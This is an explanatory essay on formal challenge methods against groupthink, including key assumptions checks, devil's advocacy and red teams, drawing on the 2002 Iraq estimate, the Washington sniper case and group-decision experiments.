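# Devil's advocacy, red teams and key assumptions checks against groupthink

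## What challenge methods are and what they are meant to fix

A challenge method is a formal procedure for making a group question a view it already holds. Intelligence services, armed forces and companies use these methods because people who agree with each other seldom look for reasons to change their minds. Five methods come up repeatedly. In a key assumptions check, a team lists the premises its judgement rests on and rates how well the evidence supports each one. A devil's advocate is someone the group assigns to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the objection. A red team plays the adversary or attacks a plan to find weaknesses. In a rival-team exercise, two teams analyse the same evidence separately and then compare their conclusions. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree conduct a joint study and agree on the tests before anyone knows the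 results.

Devil's advocacy is the oldest of these methods. According to Marchio's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (2023), Pope Sixtus V created the office of devil's advocate in the late sixteenth century. Its holder, formally the Promoter of the Faith, had to document every possible argument against a candidate for sainthood. Modern versions also make it someone's job to raise objections.

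### Groupthink, and three faults people confuse with it

Challenge methods are meant to counter what is usually called groupthink. The Yale psychologist Irving Janis introduced his theory of it in 1971, drawing on case studies of American fiascos such as the unreadiness at Pearl Harbor and the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba. In his model, a tight-knit group under stress, cut off from outside experts and led by someone with a known preference, starts to value agreement over critical appraisal. Members censor themselves, explain away warnings and consider few alternatives, which leads to bad decisions. The evidence for this model is thin, although textbooks often present it as established fact. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies, none of which supported the whole chain from conditions to symptoms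 to defective decisions. In 2000 the researcher Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the model's predictions in an experiment. Two were supported and seven had significant results in the opposite direction, according to Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, gave a more favourable assessment, crediting the research with "considerable heuristic value", but being a useful source of ideas falls well short of confirming the model. The word can still be used loosely for a close group's tendency to protect its agreement instead of testing it. Aldag accepts that usage, provided nobody takes an example of it as proof of the rest of Janis's model.

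The weakness of the theory matters because Janis also gave advice. Leaders should hold back their own opinions, several groups should work on the same problem, outside experts should attend, and each meeting should have a devil's advocate. This may well be good advice, but it needs its own evidence. Aldag and Fuller, in *Beyond Fiasco*, had already complained in 1993 that people were generalising widely from a small and restricted set of cases. The model may even be wrong about cohesion. Janis thought cohesion was necessary for groupthink, but in one study that Aldag cites, more cohesive groups censored themselves less and dissented more. If that holds generally, breaking up a friendly team to get fresh thinking is a mistake.

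Three other faults produce failures that look like those of groupthink. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that fits what one already thinks. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, rightly lists it separately from groupthink, since an analyst working alone can be badly affected by it.

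Fear of speaking up is closer to the opposite problem, because people have doubts but keep quiet about them. They may be protecting their careers, or each may assume that everyone else is convinced, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Such a group needs to make people feel safe voicing the doubts they already have, rather than come up with new ideas.

Shared bad information can also mislead a group. Ten analysts can reason independently and argue freely, and still all be wrong because they read the same false report.

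The October 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons shows how hard it is to tell these faults apart afterwards. Officials started work by 12 September and printed the document on 1 October, although such estimates typically take three to six months. They skipped the usual panel of outside experts. The vice chairman of the council that produced the estimate later told investigators that any such panel would have been "an amen chorus". In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the major judgements were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying reporting. It blamed a collective presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, called this groupthink, and noted that the agencies had not used their existing formal mechanisms for challenging assumptions.

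The same record supports other diagnoses. One is shared bad information, since most of the reporting on mobile biological weapons came from a single human source to whom the agencies never had direct access. The Air Force also dissented openly, in a footnote about what Iraq's small drones were for, and Government Executive's *Managing Information* (2004) describes intelligence reports that contradicted the estimate's conclusion, some of which the estimate's drafters never included. The political scientist Robert Jervis reviewed the official inquiries in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), faulted them for hindsight and pointed to confirmation bias. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, he also argued that assuming Iraq had the weapons made the most sense given its past behaviour. If Jervis is right, a good challenge in September 2002 would have lowered the analysts' confidence but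 not changed their best guess.

### Where the techniques came from

Most challenge methods in intelligence work are structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's reasoning visible so that others can examine it. Some of these techniques involve no opponent, such as structured brainstorming and the use of indicators, observable signs that analysts choose in advance and review periodically to see which way events are moving. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst writes down a complete set of explanations, compares the evidence with all of them, and concentrates on the evidence against each one. The last step matters most because a favourite theory usually has plenty of evidence to support it.

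Richards Heuer laid much of the groundwork for these methods at the CIA. Between 1978 and 1986 he wrote articles for the agency's analysts on what cognitive psychologists had learned about judgement under uncertainty, and the agency republished them as a book, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Heuer argued that people take in information through mental models they have already built. They cannot stop doing this, but they can learn to notice it and adopt procedures to offset it. In the book's foreword, Douglas MacEachin, a former head of CIA analysis, described a failure he had seen many times, in which analysts reasoned validly from plausible premises and agreed almost unanimously on a forecast that turned out "dead wrong" because one premise was false. Such a premise is a load-bearing assumption, meaning that the conclusion fails if the assumption is false. MacEachin valued expertise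 highly but thought that experts fell into the same traps, and that their confidence could make the effects worse.

Attempts to build challenge into the institution began before Heuer's articles, and the first one failed. US agencies did not foresee the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the same surprise that led Israel to set up a devil's advocate office. Three weeks after the war began, the CIA's director, William Colby, wrote to Henry Kissinger that analysis needed "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus". His staff took until November 1974 to produce a proposal. According to Marchio, most of the managers and senior officers they interviewed opposed a standing challenge office. The staff also noticed that the options managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have any real effect, and no order followed the proposal. Marchio nonetheless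 credits the lessons of that attempt with helping to bring about later ones, including the Red Cell, a unit that the director of central intelligence created after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Because of the Iraq failure, challenging analysts' conclusions became official policy. The Toledo Blade (2004) reported that on the day the Senate report came out, the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, said the agency would add devil's advocate reviews to all future national intelligence estimates. Congress then wrote the idea into the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. Section 1017 gave the new Director of National Intelligence 180 days to set up a process and make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct "alternative analysis" of their products "as appropriate", wording that does not require anyone to challenge any particular estimate. Section 1019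 is more concrete. It requires regular reviews of finished intelligence by someone who did not help produce it, and the reviewer should check, among other things, whether the analysts distinguished evidence from assumptions.

The methods reached a wide readership through the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, whose public version dates from March 2009. An earlier edition must have been in use, because the Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) describes itself as a companion to it. The CIA's 45-page booklet covers twelve techniques in three groups. Diagnostic techniques expose assumptions and arguments, contrarian ones challenge current thinking, and imaginative ones open up new perspectives and scenarios. Agencies have greatly increased their use of such techniques since the Iraq failure, but they have rarely measured whether analysis improved.

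### The five methods compared

| Method | What it attacks | Who does the attacking | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key assumptions check | The premises under a judgement | The team itself, sometimes with an outside facilitator | A list of premises, each with a rating of its support |
| Devil's advocate | The conclusion | An assigned insider, who may not believe the objection | A case against the prevailing view |
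| Red team | A plan, or the group's reading of the adversary | People outside the planning group, often in the adversary's role | Weaknesses in the plan, or moves the adversary might make |
| Rival-team exercise | The reading of the evidence, often evidence about an adversary | A second team, which may include outsiders or sincere dissenters | Two assessments to set side by side |
| Adversarial collaboration | The point on which two camps disagree | Sincere dissenters on both sides | A joint test, with a result that both sides agreed in advance to count |

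The column on who does the attacking matters more than it may seem. Authentic dissent is disagreement from someone who holds the opposing view. An assigned advocate can use the same words, but listeners know the advocate is playing a part, and several of the officials Colby's staff interviewed thought this made the exercise artificial. However, an assignment gives cover to a junior analyst who would never volunteer an objection but can deliver one on instruction.

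No single method deals with every fault. A key assumptions check can expose an unreliable shared source if someone asks where the premise came from. A devil's advocate who works from the same files as everyone else will probably rely on the same false report, and so will a rival team, because the exercise gives both teams the same evidence. A rival team with different leanings is well suited to countering confirmation bias, but a like-minded team may repeat the first team's reading.

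"Red team" has the least settled meaning of these terms. The 2004 law gives "red-team analysis" as the common name for alternative analysis in general, which would cover nearly every row of the table. The U.S. Army's *Red Team Handbook* is largely about how a group thinks and talks, with chapters on tools and practices for structuring a discussion. In AI companies, the phrase mostly refers to model red-teaming, in which testers probe an AI system for harmful or unsafe behaviour. They might try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making a weapon, and if they succeed, the developers retrain the model or add a filter. A company can do this constantly without anyone examining its reasons for building the model so quickly. A strategy red team examines plans and beliefs, including reasons like these, and if it succeeds, the people who hold them have to change their minds.

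### Four meanings of "it works"

People who say that a challenge method works may mean any of four things. The most demanding is that the group's judgements become more accurate. The second is that its confidence becomes better calibrated, so that about 80 per cent of the forecasts it makes with 80 per cent confidence come true. The third is that the group considers more alternatives, and the fourth is that somebody makes a different decision.

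A challenge method can make a team's stated confidence more realistic without making its forecasts more accurate. Suppose a team makes a hundred yes-or-no forecasts, states 95 per cent confidence in each, and gets seventy right. After a year of key assumptions checks, it makes a hundred more, states 70 per cent confidence in each, and again gets seventy right. Its forecasts are no more accurate, but its readers now know how far to trust them, which could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to start a war.

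Considering more alternatives is the easiest of the four to observe and probably the weakest. Artner and colleagues examined a small sample of intelligence papers and found that those using structured techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes, but the agencies' own quality reviews did not measure accuracy. Listing more possibilities can also make confidence less well calibrated. The same report cites academic studies in which devil's advocacy sometimes made people more confident in their original view, perhaps because they felt they had heard the other side.

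Most sponsors of these exercises want a changed decision, but that alone is a poor measure of success. Decisions can change for the worse, and a sound plan should survive a challenge. Leaders may also have reasons that no analyst's estimate addresses. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Groupthink Viewed as Culprit in Move to War* (2004) linked groupthink to the decision to go to war, although the Senate committee had examined the intelligence estimate. A more careful estimate might or might not have stopped the invasion. One of the officials interviewed in 1974 described a practical difficulty. He asked what you can do, once the devil's advocate has cited another position, except tell the policymakers to worry about it.

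Challenge methods are harder to judge when they are applied to a present-day belief such as the race argument. This argument holds that the United States must develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, as fast as possible, because China will otherwise get it first. Supporters often add that the winner's lead could be large enough to dominate everyone else, while critics dispute both the danger and the remedy. Governments and companies have to act before anyone can check the central forecast, so a challenge to the race argument must first be judged by whether it improves calibration, the alternatives considered and the decisions made.

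## The key assumptions check

The key assumptions check requires the fewest resources of the five methods, and an analyst can do it alone. The CIA's *Tradecraft Primer* allows an hour or two for it, ideally at the start of a project, with another look before the judgement is final. However, people often don't notice their most important assumptions, so they don't think to list them.

### How to carry it out

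The CIA's version has four steps: write down the current judgement, list every premise it depends on, challenge each premise, and cut the list to those that must be true for the judgement to stand.

When analysts write down the judgement, their wording can already contain an assumption. The Defense Intelligence Agency's primer gives "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example of a badly posed question. An analyst who starts with that question can list places or admit to not having found the weapons yet, but is unlikely to conclude that there are none. Asking whether Iraq has such weapons at all leaves that answer open.

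For the second step, Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson give more practical advice in their handbook of structured techniques, which *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021) quotes at length. The team invites a few outsiders, because its own members already share a mental model. Everyone writes assumptions on cards in silence, so that the first or most senior speaker doesn't set the direction. Someone copies the cards onto a whiteboard, and the group then works backwards from its conclusion to the arguments that support it, using a journalist's questions as prompts. For example, are we assuming that we know who all the key players are, or that nothing has changed since our last report?

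The group next asks why it is confident in each assumption, in what circumstances the assumption might be untrue, whether it could have been true in the past but not now, and how much the analysis would change if it were wrong. The group then sorts the assumptions into Heuer and Pherson's three categories: "basically solid", "correct with some caveats", and "unsupported or questionable". Heuer and Pherson call the last category "key uncertainties" and warn that many supposed key assumptions end up there.

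The rating measures how well the evidence supports a premise, not how much the conclusion depends on it. A team can safely ignore a poorly supported premise if the conclusion would hold without it. The premises to worry about are the poorly supported ones that the conclusion needs, and it helps to turn these into questions for the people who collect intelligence. For example, it is hard to collect evidence on whether the army is loyal to the president, but a source or satellite images might show whether the president has moved units away from the capital or stopped paying them on time.

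The check also fits into the analysis of competing hypotheses. Heuer and Pherson recommend listing key assumptions alongside the evidence in that method's matrix. Otherwise the matrix may appear to rest entirely on reports when some of its entries depend on the analyst's assumptions.

### The Washington sniper

The CIA's worked example is the sniper who killed ten people in the Washington area in October 2002. The early assumption was that the killer was a white man with military training, acting alone and driving a white van. *Key Assumptions Check*, an online guide to the technique, lists the rating a check would have given each part of that description. The last column of the table shows what became clear after the arrests.

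| Premise | Rating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The sniper is male | Highly likely but not certain | True |
| He is acting alone | Highly likely but not certain | False: he had an accomplice |
| He is white | Likely, but risky to rule out others | False: he was Black |
| He has military training | Possible, but not enough to exclude untrained suspects | True: John Muhammad was an Army veteran |
| He drives a white van | Credible witness, but over 70,000 white vans registered in the suburbs | False: he drove a blue Chevrolet Caprice |

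Three of the five premises were false, including one of the two rated highest. The premise about military training was true, though it had much weaker support. The ratings may still have been sound, since highly likely things sometimes turn out false. A check in the first week would probably not have identified the killer, but it would have given investigators a reason to keep following up reports of other cars and other kinds of suspect. It would also have shown how little the white van narrowed the search, even if the witness was right.

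The example illustrates the method but is not evidence that it works. The CIA wrote it after the arrests, when everyone knew which premises had failed. Writing "some risk" beside an assumption is much easier when you know it was wrong.

### The premise under the Iraq estimate

The October 2002 estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. These judgements all relied on the assumption that Saddam Hussein had never given up his weapons and was hiding them. Analysts had good reasons to believe this. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s. After the 1991 war, inspectors found a nuclear programme more advanced than Western agencies had realised, and Iraq obstructed the inspectors until they left in 1998. But this evidence was at least four years old, and one of Heuer and Pherson's standard questions about an assumption is "could it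 have been true in the past but no longer be true?" After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991.

The official inquiries showed that analysts had interpreted much of the newer evidence in light of this premise. The best-known example is the high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA judged that they were for centrifuges for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to that purpose and more likely to be for artillery rockets, which Iraq was already making from similar tubes. Investigators sent to Iraq after the invasion agreed with the Energy Department.

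The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in March 2005 that analysts had taken tanker trucks at suspected weapons sites for decontamination vehicles, a sign that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. But trucks of that type could also be used to carry water or fight fires. Analysts thought that activity at the sites was increasing too, but part of the apparent increase came from the United States photographing them more often.

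When searches found nothing, analysts took this as a sign that Iraq was good at concealment. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so the inference had some basis, but a premise that fits both finding something and finding nothing is almost impossible to refute. Heuer had warned the CIA's analysts years earlier that mental models can have this effect.

The Senate Intelligence Committee identified a related fault, which it called layering. Analysts based new judgements on earlier ones without carrying the earlier doubts forward, so a judgement that was "probably" true in one paper was treated as fact in the next.

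### The arithmetic of joined premises

Layering is dangerous because small doubts add up quickly. Suppose that a judgement needs five premises, and that a team is 90 per cent sure of each. If the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of one tells you nothing about the others, the chance that all five hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

Every item on the list looks solid, but the argument as a whole is only somewhat better than a coin toss.

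Premises are often linked, however, and the chance that all five hold depends heavily on how. Imagine a hundred judgements of this kind, with each premise failing in ten of them. If the five premises always fail together, perhaps because they all come from one source, ninety judgements keep all their premises. If the failures never overlap, fifty different judgements each lose one premise, and only fifty remain intact. From the five ratings alone, the team can therefore conclude only that the chance of all five holding is between 50 and 90 per cent.

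A team can get a single figure without assuming that the premises are independent. It rates the first premise, then the second supposing that the first is true, then the third supposing that the first two are true, and so on, and multiplies the ratings. If the first premise gets 90 per cent and each of the other four gets 97 per cent, the product is about 80 per cent. These conditional ratings are harder to judge, but multiplying them is always valid.

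Multiplication can also make a sound conclusion look doubtful. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him even odds at each, and put his overall chance at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than people thought, so the odds at the fourth should go up. Anyone can also lower the result by splitting the argument into more premises. Ten premises at 90 per cent, multiplied as if independent, give 35 per cent, even if the ten are the original five each split in two.

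A more basic objection is that a conclusion can be true for some other reason even when the argument for it fails. If the five premises together guarantee the conclusion, 59 per cent is only the chance that this argument succeeds. If the conclusion would also be true half the time when at least one premise fails, its overall probability is 59 per cent plus half of the remaining 41, or about 80 per cent. The product of the premises' probabilities is therefore a minimum for the conclusion's probability, and people who report it as their estimate are making a mistake.

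This objection is correct, but anyone who relies on it should name the other routes and check their premises too. Two arguments, each with a 59 per cent chance of success, give an 83 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, but only if they are independent. Wrongly assuming independence can be disastrous. Silver had written about such a case before his Trump forecast. As the Institute of Mathematical Statistics (2016) recounts, the rating agency Standard & Poor's put the chance that a type of mortgage-based security would fail within five years at 0.12 per cent. About 28 per cent of them failed. These securities pooled many loans, so a few defaults did little harm, but the agency wrongly treated the defaults as independent. When house prices fell across the country, borrowers defaulted together.

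The Iraq estimate had the same weakness. The Energy Department rejected the CIA's reading of the aluminium tubes but still agreed, on other evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. That evidence was also ambiguous, and it pointed to a weapons programme mainly if one already believed that Saddam had never given up on one, so it gave less independent support than it appeared to. Several arguments for the same conclusion justify extra confidence only to the extent that they do not depend on the same essential assumption. Analysts can check this by listing the premises of each argument separately.

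### Assumption-based planning

A team may find a weak assumption that its conclusion depends on but be unable to find out in time whether it is true. RAND researchers developed a method for this situation while helping the U.S. Army plan up to thirty years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) explains that the Army had been projecting current trends forward, which works poorly when the world is changing as fast as it was at the end of the Cold War. The RAND method starts instead from the assumptions in an existing plan.

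The method has five steps. Planners first identify the important assumptions, those whose failure would force a significant change of plan. They then ask which of these are vulnerable, meaning a plausible event within the planning period could break them. This differs from the question in a key assumptions check, because an assumption can be true today and still be vulnerable over ten years. Planners can take the remaining three steps, which produce signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions, in any order.

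A signpost is an event or threshold that warns that an assumption is failing. A shaping action tries to influence whether the assumption holds, while a hedging action prepares for its failure. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), which renamed the important assumptions "load-bearing", illustrates all three with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost. If the car has been unreliable, taking it to a garage is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action. Dewar thinks hedging actions are harder to invent than shaping actions, probably because planners have to imagine in detail that their plan has gone wrong.

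The planners of the 2003 invasion of Iraq did not hedge against the failure of a key assumption. Military Strategy Magazine quotes a history of the planning by Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor, who found that the approved plan relied heavily on Iraq's existing police and army to keep order after Saddam fell. There was "no discussion of a fallback plan". Intelligence could not have settled beforehand what Iraqi forces would do after the invasion, but planners could have kept extra troops ready for policing and treated mass desertion by Iraqi units as a signpost.

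Dewar also describes two ways assumptions get into a plan unnoticed. First, the plan itself can create them. A company that responds to a cheaper rival by rebuilding its factories in a new way depends on the equipment arriving on time and on interest rates staying stable, neither of which was part of the original problem. Second, success can hide assumptions. When a plan works for years, the conditions that made it work become part of how the organisation does things, and people stop noticing that those conditions could change.

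His cases show that the results can be modest. In late 2000 his team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans appeared to assume an endless economic boom. The planner was surprised but agreed that it would be prudent to think about a downturn. The market fell before the company had fully done so. In 1987 the team noticed that a proposed military doctrine rested on an unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The doctrine's writers changed the text to address the importance of keeping that lead, although the Army's assumption was right and the lead became more secure in later years.

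Dewar admits that the surprises a method has prevented are hard to count. In their 1993 report, Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can "prove" that a planning method works. They propose a more general test, which is whether planners find the method useful, and they consider their own method a success by that standard. The standard is low, because planners can like a method that does not improve their plans.

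### Blind spots and missing tests

A group can list only the assumptions it can see, which is the most obvious limit of a key assumptions check. A columnist in The Cipher Brief argues that analytic failures often come more from hidden assumptions about missing information than from a failure to connect the information available. Silent card-writing and prompts help a little, and outsiders probably help more. Dewar suggests showing outsiders the list with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which invites them to point out an obvious one that is missing. He reports that some of the most critical hidden assumptions came to light this way.

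Heuer and Pherson want the outsiders to be respected analysts who know the subject in general but have no prior commitment to any set of assumptions about the question. Such people may have been scarce in September 2002. The official who predicted "an amen chorus" from outside experts on Iraq evidently thought they shared the drafters' premise.

Software might provide another outside reading of a report. In 2025, according to *Key Assumptions Check*, Scott Roberts used the language model GPT-4 to extract assumptions from a finished report on North Korean IT workers. It produced about thirty, of "varying quality". Some were not really assumptions, because the report supported them with evidence elsewhere. Roberts had to feed the report to the model in pieces, so it could not compare a claim on one page with evidence on another. Newer models can process far longer documents at once, which should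 reduce that error. It is unclear whether they would detect a premise that nearly everyone writing on a subject shares, since they were trained on that writing.

Even when a team identifies a premise, it may not test it properly, because the people who rate it usually believe it. The analysts who wrote the Iraq estimate could have listed "Saddam has kept his weapons" and rated it "basically solid". They would then have had a record of checking their assumptions, and might have felt even more confident. The middle category, "correct with some caveats", is also broad enough to fit almost any premise. A team can make the ratings more rigorous by writing the best evidence for each premise beside its rating, with the source and date, and by having outsiders rate the list before the insiders speak. On Iraq, the dates would have shown that much of the evidence was old.

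Nobody appears to have tested the check directly. *Key Assumptions Check / Assumption Mapping*, a practitioners' guide generally favorable to the method, states that no controlled or comparative study has isolated it and shown that it improves accuracy or decisions. Supporters most often cite a RAND pilot study, but it covered structured techniques as a group and cannot show what this one contributes. A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give several teams the same files from an obscure historical case, have half of them run the check, and compare both groups' forecasts and stated confidence with what happened. Until someone does this, the best argument for the method is that it takes an hour or two and sometimes turns up a premise nobody had noticed.

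## Devil's advocacy and what experiments found

In a key assumptions check, people who share a view look for its weak points themselves. Devil's advocacy gives that job to one person, and the others usually know the role was assigned. Experiments suggest that this knowledge weakens the method, although an assigned advocate can still be better than no challenge.

### The original office and its modern versions

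The Catholic Church's devil's advocate, the Promoter of the Faith, followed a stricter procedure than most modern devil's advocates do. He held a permanent post, could see the whole file, and challenged the evidence of a candidate for sainthood's virtues and miracles in writing. A lawyer for the candidate had to answer in writing, and the officials who judged the case read both documents.

Pope John Paul II reformed the canonisation process in 1983 and removed most of the promoter's adversarial role. He canonised nearly 500 people, compared with 98 by all the earlier popes of the twentieth century. This increase is weak evidence that the promoter had kept standards high, because the same reform reduced the number of miracles required, and John Paul II wanted more saints from more countries.

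Companies and governments borrowed the title of devil's advocate but not most of the procedure. A chair may just ask a colleague to spend ten minutes arguing the other side. The CIA's *Tradecraft Primer* sets out a more demanding version, in which the devil's advocate picks out the assumptions that seem most open to challenge, re-examines the evidence for them, and builds the best case for a different explanation.

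Management researchers distinguish devil's advocacy from dialectical inquiry, which Richard Mason proposed for corporate planning in 1969. A group using dialectical inquiry lists the assumptions behind its plan, replaces them with plausible opposites, and builds a complete second plan on those. Supporters of the two plans then debate them using the same data, and the managers decide which assumptions to keep. Cosier points out that this requires someone to specify an alternative course of action, which a devil's advocate need not do. If a company wanted to build a factory in Poland, a devil's advocate could stop after pointing out that the sales forecast depends on a single customer. A dialectical inquiry team would have to present a full rival plan, such as licensing the design to a local manufacturer, with its own costs and risks.

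Mason thought that criticism alone was destructive, because it could leave managers with a damaged plan and nothing to replace it. But a rival plan takes much longer to prepare than a critique, and a debate between two plans can distract people from a third option. Requiring an alternative also silences anyone who can see that a plan will fail but doesn't know what to do instead.

An organisation can order either procedure, but to get authentic dissent it can only find people who already disagree and make sure they get a hearing.

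### Experiments that favoured the advocate

The best-known comparison of these methods is a 1986 experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan. They had small groups of MBA students recommend a strategy for a company described in a business case. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members wrote recommendations and the assumptions behind them, the other half criticised these, and the first half revised them until both could accept the result. In the dialectical inquiry groups, the other half wrote a counter-plan. The consensus groups discussed the case until they agreed.

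Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions of groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy above those of the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily, and were keener to work together again.

A follow-up, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), compared each group's work with the average of what its members produced individually. Groups using either conflict method did significantly better than that average, but consensus groups did not. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers, and the conflict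 methods again came out ahead, which makes it less likely that the advantage is limited to students.

It is less clear which of the two conflict methods is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions than the dialectical inquiry groups, the opposite of what the 1986 study found. They also took longer to produce their plans, even though dialectical inquiry looks more laborious.

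In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the laboratory studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. Researchers usually compared devil's advocacy with what Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, call "expert-based approaches", in which people receive unchallenged advice from an expert.

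In many of these early experiments, a person working alone read an expert's recommendation, with or without a written critique, and then made a judgement. This is a good way to test whether a counterargument helps a reader think, but it leaves out the social pressure from bosses and colleagues that devil's advocacy is supposed to counter.

### Experiments that favoured real disagreement

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that role-playing could reproduce the benefits of real disagreement. In one experiment, she and her colleagues asked people to decide how much compensation someone should receive. Each participant favoured a low figure and learned on the first ballot that two others did too. In some groups, another person favoured a high figure.

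Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes how the researchers isolated the effect of sincerity by programming all the messages in advance, so that B's arguments were identical in every version. Some participants thought B believed the arguments, while others thought the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced the devil's advocate mainly listed thoughts that supported their original view, which psychologists call bolstering. Bolstering may explain the rise in confidence that Artner and colleagues noted after some uses of devil's advocacy.

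In that experiment, participants did not know what the devil's advocate really thought, and this uncertainty could have caused the result. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore tested an advocate whom the group knew to agree with the assigned position, one it knew to disagree, and one whose opinion it did not know. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. The authentic dissenter, who raised objections without being assigned to, did better than all three advocates, including the one known to believe the objections.

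Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that you can't argue with a person who is pretending. If you answer a sincere opponent badly, she will raise another objection, and you may have to keep thinking. A devil's advocate can stop when the exercise is over, and listeners who dislike an objection can tell themselves it is only part of the exercise.

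In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies into groups of three. In some groups all three members already preferred the same option, while others contained a majority and a minority. The researchers ran both types of group with and without a devil's advocate and measured whether members looked mainly for information that supported the option they favoured. Real disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than the advocate did. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, because people who are sure of a choice see little reason to read the case against it.

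A sincere dissenter can help a group without being right. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 three-person groups to choose the best of four job candidates. The best choice became clear only when members combined facts that each held separately, a setup known as a hidden profile. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the right candidate. Groups whose members disagreed found the right one more often, even when nobody had started with the right answer. The disagreement gave people a reason to go through the facts instead of confirming a choice they had already made.

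### Does devil's advocacy "work"?

In some experiments, an appointed devil's advocate improved the quality of plans and judgements, but other experiments found that groups with an appointed advocate produced little more original thinking than groups with no dissenter. Popular accounts often overlook the improvements and conclude that the method is useless. Varol (2018), for example, writes that "It doesn't work", citing only the findings on original thinking.

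Much of the apparent contradiction arises because researchers compared devil's advocacy with different alternatives. It tends to do better than unchallenged advice or a search for consensus, but worse than authentic dissent. If everyone on a team sincerely agrees, there is no authentic dissent to hear, so the relevant comparison is with no challenge. A leader who knows that somebody disagrees should listen to that person instead of assigning the objection to someone else.

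The advocates also did very different amounts of work. In the 1986 experiment, half the group examined a written plan, and the other half had to revise it until the critics were satisfied. In Nemeth's compensation experiment, one stranger sent a few messages that participants could ignore. The 1986 procedure is much closer to the Vatican's. Some of its benefit may come from the obligation to respond, which any organisation can impose even if it has no sincere dissenters.

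The researchers also measured different things. Judges can score a plan higher for being more thorough, but that score doesn't show whether the plan would succeed. A list of thoughts shows how people reacted to an objection, but a person can have many defensive thoughts and still make a better decision a week later. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey studied the tendency to persist with a failing course of action or even put more into it. This outcome is closer to what a government or company cares about. Participants first decided individually how to divide money between two alternatives, then discussed the question in groups of three, and the researchers looked at how each group divided the money. As in the 2002 experiment, some groups agreed from the start and others didn't, and some had a devil's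 advocate.

The value of devil's advocacy also depends on whether the group already has a dissenter. If it does, an advocate may add little and could even take up time that the real minority needs. The method is most useful in a unanimous group, but the advocate is also most obviously playing a part there.

Either kind of challenge strains relations within a group. De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis of team studies found that teams with more disagreement about their work tended to perform worse and be less satisfied. The disagreement may not have caused this, because a team whose project is failing has more to argue about. Still, the finding is a reason to be careful about applying results from students who will never see each other again to teams that have to work together for years. Members of those teams may remember who attacked whose plan.

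### George Ball and the tame dissenter

Leaders can also use a devil's advocate to feel they have considered objections when they have only listened to them. The usual example is George Ball, the second-ranking official in Lyndon Johnson's State Department, who opposed the American war in Vietnam. In October 1964 he wrote a 67-page memorandum questioning the assumptions behind the policy. He argued that bombing North Vietnam was unlikely to produce a settlement and that once the United States began to escalate, it would have difficulty controlling where the escalation ended. Johnson did not see the memorandum until early 1965.

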